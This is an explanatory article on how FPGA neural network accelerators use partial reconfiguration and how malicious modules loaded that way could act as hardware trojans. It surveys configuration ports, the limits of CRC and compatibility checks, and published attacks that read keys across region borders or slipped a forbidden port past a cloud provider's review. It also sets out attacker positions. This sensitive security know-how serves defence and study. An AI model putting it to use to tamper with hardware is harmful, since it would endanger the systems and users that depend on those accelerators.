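# Hardware trojans loaded by partial reconfiguration into running FPGA neural network accelerators

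## What is partial reconfiguration, and why do neural network accelerators use it?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring can change after manufacture. A file of configuration data and commands, called the bitstream, determines its circuits, and loading a different bitstream changes them. Partial reconfiguration means loading a smaller file, a partial bitstream, that rewrites one part of the chip while the rest keeps running. Neural network accelerators are circuits built for fast inference, which means running a trained network. Some use partial reconfiguration to swap their own parts in and out during operation, which can make a network fit on a chip that would otherwise be too small.

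Partial reconfiguration could also load a hardware trojan, which is a malicious change to a circuit. The trojan could arrive inside a module, a circuit that the system loads at runtime into an area reserved for swapping. A trojan usually has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and an effect, the harm that follows. The trigger might be a particular input value, a certain number of operations or an external signal, and the effect might be a wrong result or a data leak. Until the trigger occurs, the circuit behaves as specified, so an ordinary functional test can easily miss the change. A few trojans have no trigger and act as soon as they start running.

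### Configuration memory and frames

*Dynamic reconfiguration of hardware accelerators using Partial Reconfiguration* (Tijhuis, 2026) describes an FPGA in its simplest form as an array of logic blocks joined by configurable wiring. A basic logic block contains a lookup table, a flip-flop and a multiplexer. The lookup table is a tiny memory that holds one output bit for every combination of inputs. A table with four inputs has sixteen entries, which a designer can fill in to compute any logic function of four bits. The flip-flop holds a bit until the next clock tick, and the multiplexer selects whether the block outputs the lookup table's current result or the held bit. Modern FPGAs add larger blocks of memory and dedicated circuits for multiplying and adding. Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so these circuits perform much of an accelerator's computation.

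Configuration memory holds all the chip's settings, including the entries of the lookup tables, the routes that signals take across the chip, and the voltage standards of the pins. AMD, which makes most of the chips discussed here (formerly under the name Xilinx), arranges this memory in frames tiled across the device (*Configuration Frames*, 2025). A frame is the smallest addressable piece of configuration memory, and every operation must act on whole frames. A partial bitstream therefore consists of new frames and the commands that specify where they go.

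Configuration memory on these chips loses its contents when the power goes off, so the FPGA has to load a full bitstream at the next start, usually from a flash memory chip on the same board. Partial reconfiguration changes the configuration memory but not the flash chip, so anything loaded only that way disappears at power-off until something loads it again.

### Dividing the design

Before loading a design that uses partial reconfiguration onto the FPGA, the designer marks out one or more reconfigurable regions, which are areas of the chip reserved for modules. Everything outside them forms the static region, which is meant to stay unchanged after start-up. It typically holds the links to memory, the control logic and the connection to a host computer. On a shared or data-centre FPGA, the operator's static design is called the shell.

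AMD's design software then places each module inside the borders of its region and fixes the points where wires cross the border, so every module for that region uses the same connections. The region must be big enough for its largest module. The software produces one full bitstream for the whole chip and a partial bitstream for each module. AMD calls the technique Dynamic Function eXchange.

AMD's *Dynamic Function eXchange (DFX)* describes an example of this arrangement for the company's small Kria boards. The shell has two reconfigurable regions of equal size, which AMD calls slots. The ready-made modules include encryption circuits, signal filters and a neural network processor. A background program on the board's Linux system manages the loading. A user can combine modules in the two slots without recompiling the whole design.

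### One swap, step by step

A language-model accelerator can swap modules between the two phases of answering a prompt. The model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, a phase called prefill, and then produces its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, a phase called decoding. Both phases use attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, but prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decoding mostly fetches stored data from memory. *PD-Swap* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator that loads one attention module for prefill and replaces it with another for decoding. It runs on the KV260, a board with a chip from AMD's Zynq family, which combines Arm processor cores with FPGA logic.

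The swap begins when the configuration controller chooses a module. The controller is the hardware or firmware that fetches partial bitstreams and sends them to the chip. In PD-Swap, it is software on the Arm cores. When the last attention layer finishes, a small circuit in the prefill module signals the software, which then selects the decoding module.

Next the system isolates the region. While new frames are replacing old ones, the half-written circuit could output meaningless signals, and the static region must not act on them. The chip has no dedicated pin for this. According to AMD's *System Design for Configuring an FPGA* (2023), the design itself has to hold back enable signals and stop clocks before a partial load. In *Interpolation of Non-Linear Functions for LLMs using Partial Reconfiguration in FPGAs*, Morales Monge, Jiménez Chacón and colleagues (2026) used a shutdown manager,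 a block in the static region that cuts off traffic to and from the module when software commands it.

The controller now fetches the partial bitstream. Embedded systems often keep these files in the board's main memory for quick use, but they can also come from a flash chip or another computer. The controller then streams the file into a configuration port, which is any interface for writing or reading configuration memory. The FPGA does not need to be told that the file is partial. It writes the frames to the locations specified by the commands in the file, replacing the old module.

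Finally, the controller resets the new module so that it starts from a known state, and reconnects it to the static region. The first few decoding operations do not involve attention and could run early, but Zhang and colleagues' system does not start decoding until it receives confirmation that the whole file has loaded. This confirmation does not show what the new circuit will do.

### The configuration ports

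AMD's chips offer several ways into configuration memory. The table lists the main ones, with the highest rates that AMD publishes for single-die chips of its UltraScale+ generation. (Chips assembled from several dies are slower on some ports.)

| Port | Who normally drives it | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| JTAG | A developer with a debug cable | 66 Mb/s |
| SelectMAP | A separate processor or logic chip on the same board | 4.0 Gb/s |
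| ICAP (Internal Configuration Access Port) | A circuit inside the FPGA itself | 6.4 Gb/s |
| PCAP (Processor Configuration Access Port) | Software on the Arm cores of a Zynq chip | Not in AMD's table |
| MCAP (Media Configuration Access Port) | A host computer, over PCI Express | 6.4 Gb/s |

JTAG is an industry-standard interface for testing chips on a circuit board. It moves one bit at a time and is slow, but in the UltraScale generation it stays available whatever configuration mode the board designer has selected, according to AMD's *Configuration Interfaces*. SelectMAP is a parallel port up to 32 bits wide and suits boards on which another chip manages start-up.

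Unlike the other two, the ICAP is driven by the FPGA's own logic, so a design can rewrite part of itself. Xilinx introduced it with the Virtex-II chips in 2001. The partial bitstream can enter through ordinary pins or fast serial links, and the static region can examine it before passing it to the ICAP.

Zynq chips usually load partial bitstreams through the processor port, as PD-Swap does. Linux has an interface for loading them at runtime. AMD's *FPGA Manager Solution* (2025) lists full and partial bitstreams among the types this interface accepts, and the same software can read configuration data back. The board's operating system can therefore load a module into an embedded accelerator as an ordinary operation.

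FPGA cards in servers and workstations connect to their host by PCI Express, the standard slot for expansion cards. The host can write through the MCAP, or it can send the file to a circuit in the static region that feeds the ICAP. The two ports have the same nominal speed, but Tijhuis got less than 3 MB/s, under one per cent of that speed, from AMD's default MCAP route on an Alveo U50 accelerator card, and judged this too slow for most work that swaps modules during operation.

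Other manufacturers' chips have similar ports. For its Agilex 7 chips, Altera lists a 32-bit streaming port at 4 Gb/s and a JTAG port at 30 Mb/s. Access to any one working port is enough to change the circuits, unless the designer has locked that port.

### How long a load takes

The time for a load depends on the size of the partial bitstream and the rate of the port. If the file has *S* bytes, and the port takes *w* bytes on each of *f* clock ticks per second, the transfer takes at least

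*t* = *S* / (*w* × *f*).

A partial bitstream of 3.86 MB takes at least 9.65 ms to load through a 32-bit port running at 100 MHz, because the port accepts at most 4 bytes per cycle, or 400 MB per second. AMD's published tables give this width and clock rate for the ICAP and SelectMAP ports of its 7 series chips. The ICAP of an UltraScale+ chip runs at up to 200 MHz, which would halve the time to about 4.8 ms. JTAG at 66 Mb/s would take almost half a second, and the PCI Express route at the speed Tijhuis measured would take about 1.3 seconds.

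Small modules load much faster. One of AMD's example bitstreams, for a design that shifts a pattern of lights, has 1,211,072 bits and would pass through a 7 series ICAP in about 0.4 ms. All these load times are lower bounds, since a real swap also includes isolation and reset, and the memory that holds the file may be slower than the port.

*Dynamic Partial Reconfiguration of FPGAs for Energy-Efficient Machine Learning Inference*, by Chen, Deng and colleagues, reports a measured time very close to the example's, at 10 ms per swap for modules with 4 MB files, or again 400 MB/s. More generally, *InTAR* (2025) puts the overhead of partial reconfiguration at 10 to 100 ms. It contrasts this with coarse-grain reconfigurable arrays, which keep all their processing units in place and switch only the connections between them. These arrays can switch in around 10 nanoseconds, at least a million times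 faster, but they need extra circuitry and wiring.

A camera system that handles 30 images a second has 33 ms for each one. A 10 ms swap would take nearly a third of that time, so the designer needs a good reason to include one.

### Why inference systems swap modules

Accelerators most often use partial reconfiguration because the network is too big for the chip. Chen and colleagues wanted to detect vehicles in 1024 by 1024 pixel aerial images using an Ultra96-V2, a small board whose FPGA has less than 1 MB of on-chip memory. Their network has 10 fully connected layers and 125 convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image). They built four modules, one for the fully connected layers and three for different shapes of convolution. No two modules fit on the chip together, so the system loads them in turn into a region that covers nearly the whole FPGA.

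They considered avoiding the swaps by using a single matrix multiplication circuit for both kinds of layer, but each patch of the image under a filter would then have to become a separate column of a matrix. For a filter of 3 by 3 pixels moving one pixel at a time, this would store nearly every input value nine times, in a network where traffic to and from main memory is already the main problem. With swapping, the system draws 3.4 watts, half of it in the Arm cores. However, if each module loads once per image, the loads alone take about 40 ms, which is longer than the roughly 33 ms between images from a camera running at 30 images a second.

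An earlier case study, *Partial Reconfiguration for Energy-Efficient Inference on FPGA* (2024), took a similar approach to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. It ran the network's layers one after another in a single region, so the accelerator needed much less of the chip's logic.

PD-Swap had a related problem, because placing its two attention modules side by side would have brought the design to 106% of the chip's lookup tables. Having them share one region reduced this to 87%. The swap takes about 45 ms and happens once per request. Attention finishes before the rest of prefill, so Zhang and colleagues start the load early, while the static region completes the remaining arithmetic, which takes about 31 ms for a 128-token prompt. They report that this hides about 75% of the delay, although 31 out of 45 is closer to 69%. The user waits for the remaining 14 ms or so, which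 hardly matters when prefill can last several seconds.

PD-Swap's speed advantage grows with the length of the text. It decodes 1.11 times as fast as a static accelerator for the same model on the same board when the text is 64 tokens long, and 2.02 times as fast at 2,048 tokens. Its best speed is 27.8 tokens per second at 4.9 watts, compared with 25 at 4.8 watts for the static design, so it uses about 8% less energy per token. Both designs have a perplexity of 12.79 on a standard body of text (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better). The scores are equal, as expected, because the swap changes the circuit that does the arithmetic but not the model's weights.

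Partial reconfiguration can also swap smaller parts of an accelerator, such as single functions. Morales Monge and colleagues built swappable modules for the exponential and the sigmoid, which neural networks use constantly and which take a lot of logic to build. Each module approximates its curve with short straight lines. In the 32-bit version, loading one module at a time took 48% fewer lookup tables than a static design that holds both. In the 16-bit version, it took 46% fewer. While computing, the swappable design drew 5 to 7% more power than the static one, a difference of less than 0.02 watts.

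Here the swap is slow compared with the computation. It takes 2.71 to 2.80 million clock cycles, or 27 to 28 ms at the design's target clock of 100 MHz. The 32-bit exponential module can process about 64,000 values in about 75,000 cycles, so one swap takes as long as about 37 such runs. The authors therefore recommend the method for occasional changes and advise against using it to switch at every layer or token. Their measurements also suggest that changing precision would gain little on this design, because the 16-bit modules finish a large batch only about 11% sooner than the 32-bit ones and draw almost the same power.

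A system may also change its hardware because the load on the board has changed. In *DPUConfig*, Patras, Lalis and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent to choose among 26 configurations of AMD's Deep Learning Processor Unit (DPU), a ready-made processor for image networks that comes in several sizes. The most efficient size depends on the network and on what else is running. For the small network MobileNetV2, two mid-sized units were best on an otherwise idle board, but two smaller ones were best when other programs competed for the processor or the memory. Even with the memory under heavy load, the agent averaged 95% of the best possible energy efficiency, compared with 35% for always choosing the fastest configuration.

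Changing the configuration in that system takes 384 ms for the hardware and another 507 ms to load the DPU's instructions. Patras and colleagues do not specify whether the hardware load is partial or covers the whole chip, so its time is poor evidence of how fast partial reconfiguration is. The system does show that a delay of nearly a second can be acceptable when a network then runs for minutes.

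In data centres, cloud operators rely on partial reconfiguration to divide a device's time between customers or jobs, according to the survey *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026). In *VersaSlot*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the delays that arise when several applications on a shared FPGA compete to load their modules and block one another's tasks.

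Sharing and swapping both make the static design and the modules that run beside it less dependent on each other. AMD presents this as an advantage of the Kria design. The static design and the modules have separate life cycles, and a company can send a new module to boards already in the field without updating or rebuilding the static design.

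## Why does a check before deployment not cover what is loaded later?

Before deploying an accelerator, its developers can simulate each module, run it on a test board and use the chip maker's software to check that it matches the static region. These checks show that certain files, in certain combinations, behaved as intended. Partial reconfiguration can later load a different combination or an untested module, so the earlier results are poor evidence about the circuits actually running. They stay relevant only if a check at load time ensures that each new file is one the developers tested.

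### What developers can check in advance

AMD's tools build a design with swappable parts as a series of configurations. Each configuration is a complete design with one module in every region. The number of configurations depends on the number of modules, according to Xilinx (2021). All configurations use the same placement and routing for the static region, so a module built in one can run in another.

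A command called pr_verify compares finished designs two at a time to confirm that their static parts are the same. In AMD's *Verification Passes*, a script runs it on three pairs of designs whose static logic should be identical. The command does not examine what a module computes, so a module with a trojan would pass if its author had built it on the right static design.

Functional tests do examine what a module computes, but only for the modules and combinations that the developers try. Suppose an accelerator has four reconfigurable regions, and each can hold any of five modules. The choices are independent, so the number of possible combinations is

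5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5^4 = 625.

Five configurations are enough to produce all 20 partial bitstreams, because each configuration places one module in each of the four regions. The developers could therefore have every file they need after building less than 1% of the possible combinations.

The order of loading can matter too, for example if one module leaves data in a shared memory and the next module reads it. Each of the 625 combinations allows 16 different swaps, since any of the four regions can change to any of four other modules. Testing all 10,000 swaps for one minute each would take almost a week.

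Real designs are often smaller. Xilinx's *Kria K26 SOM DFX Example Hardware Design* has two regions with four accelerators for each, which gives 16 combinations. PD-Swap has two attention modules that share one region, so it has only two states to test. Even in a large design, developers may not need to test every combination if the modules affect each other only through a few well-understood connections. However, AMD presents composing new combinations at runtime as an advantage of designs with several slots, and a system used this way will eventually run combinations that nobody has tested.

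Unlisted modules are a more serious problem. If someone builds a sixth module that fits all four regions in the example, the number of combinations rises from 625 to 6^4 = 1,296. The new module appears in 671 of them, and no earlier test covers those. Even an accelerator with a single region has no fixed number of possible states, because someone could always build another circuit that fits.

### What happens when a load goes wrong

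Full and partial loads differ in what happens when the file is damaged. After loading a full bitstream, the FPGA checks it for errors before starting the design. AMD's *Partial BIT File Integrity* (2025) explains that if this check fails, the corrupt design never becomes active. The board can then try another file.

A partial load cannot work like this, because the rest of the chip is already running. By default, the chip checks the file only after writing it into configuration memory, and by then the damaged circuit may be active. AMD warns that such a circuit could damage the FPGA if it runs for a long time. The chip reports the error by pulling one of its pins low, but the configuration controller has to detect the signal and respond. The pin also reports errors during start-up, so a board that monitors it may react to a failed module swap as if the whole chip had failed to start.

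An error in the file can also affect logic outside the module. An incorrect address could send a frame to the wrong part of the chip. Incorrect data can disrupt the static region even at the right address, because AMD's tools may route the static region's wires through a reconfigurable region. AMD considers damage to the static design very unlikely, but the only completely safe recovery is to load a new full bitstream, which resets the entire FPGA.

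For many systems this is acceptable, since they keep their partial bitstreams on the same board, where corruption is rare. The risk is greater for a system that receives its modules over a radio link. For such systems, AMD's chips from the 7 series onwards can check each frame separately and reject any that fails before it is written. The region then has no valid module, but the static region and the other modules keep working while the controller tries again or loads a known good file.

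This option is off by default. It makes an uncompressed file 4 to 5% larger, which would add roughly 0.4 to 0.5 ms to the 9.65 ms load in the earlier example. It also does not work with compressed bitstreams, so a designer has to choose between this option and the faster swaps that compression allows.

### Why error checks do not stop an attacker

The per-frame check uses a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short value that the design software calculates from the data and stores in the file. The chip repeats the calculation on the data it receives and compares the results. To calculate the CRC, the software adds zeros to the end of the data, divides by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. This works like long division, except that the digits are bits and nothing carries over from one column to the next.

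For example, if the data is 1101 and the divisor is 1011, adding three zeros to the data and dividing leaves the remainder 001, which goes into the file. If interference flips the second bit, the chip receives 1001 and calculates a remainder of 110. This does not match 001, so the chip detects the error.

Real check values are longer, often 32 bits. At that length, a random change to the data has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of producing the same remainder. This makes a CRC very good at detecting accidental damage.

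A CRC does not protect against deliberate changes, because calculating it requires no secret. To make the chip accept 1001 in the example, an attacker could store 110 beside it. The attacker may not need to do this by hand, since ordinary design software adds correct check values to any module it builds, including a malicious one. The same is true of full bitstreams, so the start-up check stops a damaged design from running, but not a malicious design with a correct CRC.

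On some systems, another CRC runs in the background to detect bits in configuration memory that radiation has flipped. The chip repeatedly checks the memory against a stored value. A partial load changes the memory, so the old value no longer matches. According to AMD, the chip automatically recalculates the value after each partial load and then resumes checking. If the new module is malicious, its frames become part of the new reference, so the background check would detect later bit flips in the trojan but not the trojan itself.

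### Does the file fit the running design?

An intact file can still be the wrong one. A company might update the static region of its accelerator and later load a module built for the old version. The module's wires might then no longer meet the static region's wires at the border.

AMD states that the hardware does not check whether a partial bitstream is compatible with the running design, and that a mismatch can cause unpredictable behaviour. The company suggests putting an identifier with the design, revision and module in front of each file, so that the configuration controller can reject the wrong file before any of it reaches configuration memory. AMD's software can also store a revision number in the bitstream, which the running design can read from a register and compare with the number in front of the new file. But developers have to build the comparison themselves, and a controller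 without one will forward any file it receives.

Altera's larger chips include such a check. According to Intel's *Partial Reconfiguration Bitstream Compatibility Checking*, written when Intel owned Altera, the configuration firmware on the Agilex 7 and the older Stratix 10 checks compatibility by default. The check supports up to 32 regions, and a developer who needs more can switch it off. On the Arria 10 and Cyclone 10 GX, the check is an option in the circuit that controls partial reconfiguration, which looks for an identifier at a fixed place in the file and stops the load if the identifier does not match.

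Checking the identifier would prevent mix-ups between old and new versions, which are probably the more common problem, but it is much less useful against an attacker. The identifier shows which static design a module was built for, and an attacker can build a malicious module for the right design. If the identifier is only a number in an unprotected file, the attacker can also copy it.

### How far one load can reach

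AMD's software places every module inside a border, which would confine a malicious module to its own region if the chip itself enforced it. Albartus, Ender and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the chip does so in *On the Malicious Potential of Xilinx’s Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)*, concentrating on Xilinx's 7 series and UltraScale families, including UltraScale+. They assumed that the attacker already has access to the ICAP and knows the bitstream format well, so their results cover what an attacker can do with the port but not how hard it is to get access. Learning the format is not much of an obstacle, because public projects have documented large parts of it.

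Only the design tools keep a partial bitstream within its region. The chip also accepts configuration frames for other locations, so someone who controls the configuration port can add, change or remove circuits anywhere the port reaches. This includes the static region, which the designer never marked as reconfigurable and which ordinary partial bitstreams leave unchanged. The change can be as small as one lookup table or one wire.

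The port can also read the circuits outside a region and the values currently held in their flip-flops and memory blocks. Overwriting a single stored value through the port is possible in theory, but Albartus and colleagues consider it impractical.

The test used a VCU118, a development board with a large Virtex UltraScale+ chip. The chip had two simulated tenants, each with its own region and output pins. One tenant ran a circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, and the other had access to the ICAP. No wires connected the two regions, but the second tenant was still able to read the first tenant's secret key from the flip-flops that stored it.

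Albartus and colleagues designed both sides of the test, so they knew which flip-flops held the key. A real attacker would have to work this out from the victim's circuit, a step the test mostly left out. At the time, no commercial cloud service placed two customers on the same FPGA. The test is strong evidence that a region's border does not prevent reading across it, but weaker evidence about how easily a stranger could find something valuable in another region.

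A circuit can also be changed while it is running. In a separate experiment, the same researchers altered a working AES circuit so that its output revealed the key. A victim is more likely to notice a change than a readout, which does not disturb the circuit. The affected circuit may behave unpredictably while its frames are being replaced, and its results may be different afterwards.

These findings also apply to other ports, because all of them lead to the same internal circuitry. Many embedded accelerators use Zynq chips. Albartus and colleagues note that software on these chips can use the processor port to do everything they describe, without any malicious circuit on the FPGA.

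Someone who only supplies a module does not control the configuration port. But if the controller forwards the supplier's file without examining it, the chip will act on everything in the file. One load could then replace the intended module and rewrite parts of the static region, such as the circuit that fetches a neural network's weights from memory. Testing the static region before deployment does not rule this out, because a later load may overwrite the tested circuit.

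### A check that missed the port

AMD's documentation requires the ICAP to be in the static region, which would limit this danger because a module should not be able to contain one. Klix, Hahn and colleagues tested this in *Silicon Heist* on F1 and F2 instances, Amazon's rentable FPGA servers.

Amazon checks customers' designs quite thoroughly before deployment. The customer uploads a finished design, and Amazon's server looks for problems such as unconnected wires, forbidden components and loops of logic that could waste power. The server then generates the bitstream itself, so the customer never handles the file. Amazon's shell controls the loading, and power and temperature are monitored while the design runs.

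A customer design with its own ICAP passed the checks, and the port worked. The design could then change its own circuits without going through Amazon's server again, so a customer could have a harmless design approved and later add circuits that the server would have rejected. Klix and colleagues also used the port to read the chip's permanent security settings on Amazon's machines. They did not try to change the settings there, but an attacker could have done so to lock Amazon out of its own FPGAs.

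Neither the rule about the static region nor a similar rule for an internal connection to the JTAG port had a physical basis. The JTAG rule was only a check in the design software, and users could turn it off. This agrees with what Albartus and colleagues found about the borders between regions.

Klix and colleagues did find one limit in the hardware. Each chip in Amazon's servers has three dies, and each die has its own ICAP and configuration circuitry. The dies form a chain that starts at a primary die, and an ICAP can reach its own die and those after it, but not those before it. Amazon's shell occupies the ICAP on the primary die, and the only ICAP available to customers is on another die, so a customer could not use it to rewrite the part of the shell on the primary die. This limit comes from the way AMD joins the dies, so it does not apply to a chip with a single die.

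The researchers informed Amazon and AMD in April 2025. Amazon confirmed the problem and now rejects customer designs that contain an ICAP, while AMD published an advisory for other cloud operators. Amazon's solution is also a check before deployment, and it is sensible because a design that has no way to reconfigure the chip cannot replace itself after approval.

An accelerator that swaps modules needs at least one port to work, so its designers cannot remove them all. Albartus and colleagues suggest a filter that lets each user access only the frames of their own region. This could keep a module inside its region but would not reveal whether the module is malicious.

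### Do newer chips enforce the borders?

AMD's Versal chips, the generation after UltraScale+, leave more of the work to firmware. They replace the older kind of bitstream with a programmable device image, which combines configuration data with software and settings for the chip's internal network, according to AMD's *Partial PDI Creation and Details* (2023). A partial image does the same job as a partial bitstream.

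The chip's firmware manages each partial load. According to AMD's *Dynamic Function eXchange* (2026), the firmware's tasks include isolating the target region, delivering the new image, and checking the image's authenticity and integrity before programming. On older chips, the designer has to arrange the isolation. Having the firmware handle it should prevent some accidents and also provides a natural place for security checks.

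Versal images also contain compatibility labels. AMD's *Versal ACAP Image Header* lists one field for the image's own identifier and another for the parent design it requires. AMD's software has a command to verify that a programmed chip matches a file, but according to AMD's *PDI Verify for Versal ACAP Devices* (2022), it compares only identification fields like these. The command would therefore not detect a difference between two images that have the same labels but different circuits.

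Developers still do part of the checking on their own computers. AMD's *Hardware Application Development*, a guide for the second generation of Versal chips, tells them to compare the identifiers of the new image and the base design before loading. They also run pr_verify, in this case to check that both designs use the same routes through the chip's internal network. They can then copy the files to the running board and load the new hardware from Linux with a single command.

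Versal therefore has more checks than its predecessors, but those that AMD describes depend on firmware, labels and design software, not on a boundary in the silicon. AMD also does not say whether the firmware would stop an authentic image that writes outside its region.

Altera's tools come closer to checking the border itself. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2024) describes a feature for FPGA owners who rent regions to clients they do not trust. For each region, the owner's software produces a mask file defining the resources a module there may use. The client submits a module in an intermediate format rather than as a finished bitstream. The software compares the module with the mask and generates the partial bitstream only if the two are compatible. A module that passes can change only the configuration bits that belong to it.

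In the 2024 guide, this feature worked only on Stratix 10 chips. Intel's *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2025) adds the Agilex 7. The feature remains optional and does not support hierarchical designs, in which one reconfigurable region contains others. The owner must also request a separate licence and turn the feature on in the project, as Intel's *Using PR Bitstream Security Verification* explains.

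Here too, software enforces the border. The comparison takes place when the owner generates the partial bitstream, before the file goes to the chip. Intel therefore tells owners to validate every client's module and never to accept a finished bitstream. A file that reaches the chip by another route has not been through the comparison, so the chip needs some way to recognise and refuse it.

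## Who could load a malicious module, and has it been done?

Several people or systems may handle a partial bitstream between the computer that builds it and the configuration memory. Anyone who can replace or alter it along the way could deliver a trojan through an ordinary module swap. Researchers have done this in the laboratory, including over a network connection, but their studies do not report a real attack of this kind.

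Duncan, Rahman and colleagues, in *FPGA Bitstream Security*, divide the life of a bitstream into five stages: generation, storage, loading, running and end of life. The bitstream is generated on a developer's computer or a build server. Large designs often include circuits from outside suppliers, who could add a trojan before the bitstream exists. A rogue employee, or someone who has tampered with the design tools, could also alter the design while the tools are processing it. A trojan added at this stage is part of the genuine file, so it can be loaded even if every later step works as intended. This risk is the same on all systems, but the later stages differ a lot between an embedded board, a data-centre card and a board that receives modules over a network.

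### An embedded board running Linux

On a board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip, the partial bitstreams are usually stored in the board's Linux file system. Xilinx's *Solution ZynqMP PL Programming* shows a typical layout, with one file for the static design and one for each module in each region. The build tools can copy these files into the system image automatically. Whoever prepares the image could replace one of them, and so could anyone who later gains administrator rights on the board. If the board boots from a removable memory card, someone with physical access could take out the card and change the files on another computer.

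When an application requests a module, Linux reads the file into main memory. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Secure bitstream programming from Linux* describes the remaining steps. The FPGA Manager, the part of Linux that handles loading, passes the file's location to Arm Trusted Firmware, a small privileged program that runs beneath the operating system. This program sends a load request to the platform management unit (PMU), a separate small processor on the same chip, whose firmware writes the file to the FPGA. Linux selects the file and the PMU firmware writes it, so the two share the work of the configuration controller.

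An ordinary application cannot write to the configuration port on such a board. Xilinx's examples run as root, the Linux account with full control of the system. But if a background service loads modules on request, an application might not need root, because it could ask the service to load a malicious file. The software also accepts partial bitstreams without a signature, and on a board set up to allow this, the firmware will load whatever Linux passes to it.

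The file is exposed again while it waits in main memory. A bitstream is too large for the chip's internal memory, according to AMD's *Bitstream Authentication Using External Memory* (2025), so the system has to use external memory that an attacker may be able to reach. If an attacker changes the copy in memory after Linux has checked the stored file, that check won't catch the change.

*TPM2.0-Supported Runtime Customizable TEE on FPGA-SoC with User-Controllable vTPM* (2025) describes a system that takes Linux out of this chain. Its modified PMU firmware no longer gives ordinary Linux access to the processor's configuration port. Only a trusted component in a protected part of the system can load modules, and it records each load. An attacker with root on Linux would also have to compromise that component to load a module.

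### A card behind a data-centre shell

A data-centre card usually has more separation between the person who supplies a module and the software that loads it. In AMD's *Abstract Shell for Multi-User Environments*, the operator is the primary user and supplies the first full bitstream. Secondary users then load their own functions as partial bitstreams. According to Xilinx's *Alveo™ Platform Loading Overview*, the shell on AMD's Alveo cards loads from flash memory when the system starts, and the users' modules are loaded later.

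The user compiles a module for a particular shell, producing a package that contains the partial bitstream and information such as the clock speed the module needs. The compiler uses pr_verify to check that the module stays within its region. This check offers the operator little protection when it runs on the user's own computer, because a malicious user could alter the package afterwards or build it with other tools.

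Xilinx's *Security of Alveo Platform* describes how the package reaches the card. The card appears to its host as two PCI Express devices. The management device controls the ICAP, the clocks and the flash memory, while the user device carries data and starts computations. In a typical cloud setup, the customer works in a virtual machine that has access only to the user device, and the operator's host keeps the management device. To load a module, the customer's driver must send the package to the management driver on the host.

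According to driver documentation posted to the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML, 2020), the management driver next checks the package's contents and its compatibility with the shell, isolates the region, and writes the bitstream through the ICAP. It then reconnects the region, sets the clocks, and waits for the memory controller to become ready.

A customer in a virtual machine cannot write to the ICAP directly but can submit a malicious module for the management driver to load. Xilinx concludes that the customer cannot load a malicious package, because the driver performs the download, but this is too strong because the driver's routine checks do not establish what the module computes. The driver can also check a signature, but it enforces this only when the host's Linux has started in secure boot mode. Operators can add their own checks or configure the driver to ignore all load requests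 from customers.

Amazon takes over the file earlier, because its own server generates the bitstream. Klix and colleagues showed that this did not stop a forbidden circuit from getting through inside a customer's design.

In all these arrangements, the operator's host handles the file last. Xilinx treats that host as part of the root of trust, so the platform does not protect against a malicious host administrator. Administrators also install new versions of the shell, which Xilinx distributes as signed packages. The installation rewrites the card's flash memory, and the new shell starts after a cold reboot of the host.

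### A board updated over a network

Some boards receive modules remotely without going through an operating system. *Remote Dynamic Partial Reconfiguration* (Johnson, Patranabis and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system for connected devices. The FPGA's static region contains an Ethernet circuit and a configuration controller. To load a module, an administrator must first give the FPGA the correct password. The administrator's computer then sends the partial bitstream to a buffer on the FPGA, and the controller passes it to the ICAP.

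The file passes from the developers to the administrator, who could change it before sending it. If the connection itself is unprotected, someone who controls network equipment along the route could change it too. The password identifies the sender but does not check the file.

Many products instead download a complete software update from a server, and the board's operating system stores it. From there, the path is the same as on the embedded Linux board. The update server is a valuable target because an attacker who controls it could reach every board it supplies.

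### Five positions for an attacker

The table compares five positions from which someone could load a malicious module. The file's signature is assumed to go unchecked unless a check is noted in the last column.

| Position | Access it presupposes | What it gains | What it still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application on the host | Permission to request a load or to change stored module files | Can submit a malicious module or replace a genuine one | Cannot write to the port itself, and the driver or firmware can refuse its file |
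| Driver or operating system | Administrator rights on the embedded board or the card's host | Can choose any file, change it in memory and disable the operating system's own checks | Cannot pass a signature check in separate firmware or hardware without the key |
| Configuration controller | Control of the firmware or static circuit that feeds the port | Can write any frames within the port's reach and falsely report a normal load | Cannot keep a change through a power cycle without also altering a stored file |
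| Third-party core with port access | A supplier's circuit in the design, connected to the ICAP | Can change circuits from inside the FPGA without help from host software | Cannot use the port if the designers withhold the connection, and needs a source for the malicious configuration data |
| Shell's operator or update service | Control of the shell, or of the servers that distribute files | Can send a malicious module to many devices, with a valid signature if it also holds the signing key | Cannot reach devices that do not accept its updates, or change copies that customers have already saved |

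The boundaries between these positions depend on the system. Root access to Linux on the embedded board may be enough to load any unsigned file, even though separate firmware operates the port. On the data-centre card, root access inside a customer's virtual machine does not allow this, because the management driver runs on another system.

The supplier of a third-party core is the least obvious attacker, because it needs no account on the host and no access to the module files. A core that manages module swaps has a legitimate reason to use the ICAP. According to *JustSTART* (2024), the chip treats this port as trusted, so the port lacks most security features. The supplier could therefore access much more of the chip than its own circuit.

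### When would a trojan be worth the trouble?

Many attackers who could load a trojan could do the same harm more easily in software. An application that runs a neural network normally handles its inputs, weights and outputs, so someone who controls the application could change the weights before sending them to the accelerator, or change the answer when it comes back. Replacing one label in an image classifier's output might take a single line of code, whereas a trojan would require a circuit that fits the region, works with the current static design and runs fast enough.

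This applies even more to an attacker with administrator rights, who can replace the whole inference program. A cloud customer's virtual machine is more limited, but it can use the user device to reach the card's memory. Xilinx acknowledges that a customer could corrupt this memory. If the accelerator keeps its weights in the card's memory, an attacker who has taken over the virtual machine could alter them directly, which would be simpler than designing a new module.

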